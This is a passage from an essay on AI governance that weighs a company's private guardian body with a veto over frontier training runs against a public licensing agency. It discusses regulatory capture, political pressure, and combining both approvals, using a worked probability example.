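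The same objection applies to the executives, whom the public did not elect either and who have money at stake. A veto is also a smaller power than theirs, because members who can only refuse cannot expose anyone to a new danger, as executives can. But a refusal may still harm people. Anthropic claims that its models could speed up the discovery of medicines, and if that is true, a mistaken halt would harm patients, among others. A guardian body thus has a better claim to the final decision than management does, because its members hold their seats to serve the public, but it still lacks the public's consent.

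A licensing agency would have that consent, at least indirectly. A legislature would set its powers, courts could review its decisions, and voters could replace the elected officials who oversee it. It could also bind every developer in the country, so a domestic rival could not train the refused model three months later. Foreign developers would remain outside its authority, including the Chinese company Moonshot, which makes one of the open models that trail the frontier by about four months.

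Agencies have their own failings, such as capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. AI companies employ many of the people who understand frontier models and can offer regulators well-paid jobs. Reviews also take time. The bill by Gottheimer and Lawler allows reviews of up to 60 days, about two-thirds as long as the March run, although the bill concerns releases.

Political pressure may be the largest problem in the United States at present. Nvidia's directors gave way to the White House over their chief executive, and an official whom the president can dismiss would be easier to sway. A government might approve risky training runs because it sees AI as a contest with China, or use licences to punish a company that had displeased it. Trustees are less exposed to pressure from the White House but more exposed to it from the company's founders, staff and investors.

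An agency and a guardian body fail under different pressures, so it could be useful to have both. Suppose the agency would stop 60% of dangerous runs and the guardian body would stop 50%, independently of each other. If every run needed approval from both, 80% of the dangerous ones would be stopped, since 0.4 × 0.5 leaves 20% approved. Requiring both approvals would also stop more safe runs by mistake. If each body would wrongly stop one safe run in ten, together they would stop 19%. A country that feared delay more than accidents could reasonably choose only one of them.

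### Preparing for public rules or replacing them

Private arrangements sometimes become law. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy, and that the same principles later informed California's and New York's laws and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Mowshowitz, who criticises the company freely, also credits it with this. But the written framework spread without the guardian body.

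Anthropic's policy treats private oversight as provisional. The company thinks it would probably be best for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers and decide whose safety arguments are good enough, possibly under national law. In the meantime, auditors and standards bodies could review those arguments by voluntary agreement.

The opposite worry is that guardian bodies become a reason not to pass laws. The best evidence for this is the White House accord of September 2026. The safety committees it promises are voluntary, but legislators reluctant to regulate can already cite them.

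David Sacks, a venture capitalist and informal adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic's leaders of pursuing "regulatory capture" and warned that their campaign for regulation could suppress cheaper open models, according to 杨. If he is right, the company's support for public rules is partly a way to burden its competitors.

Both suspicions are easier to check against a company's actions than against its statements. If a company wants its guardian body to lead to legislation, it can publish the body's refusals and reasons, so that legislators learn which dangers come up and how often. It can also agree in advance to transfer the veto to a public authority once one has the staff to use it. A company that wants to avoid regulation would probably keep the proceedings secret and cite the body whenever legislators proposed a bill. The body's members can make this harder by testifying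 in favour of a licensing law, even though it would take away most of their power.
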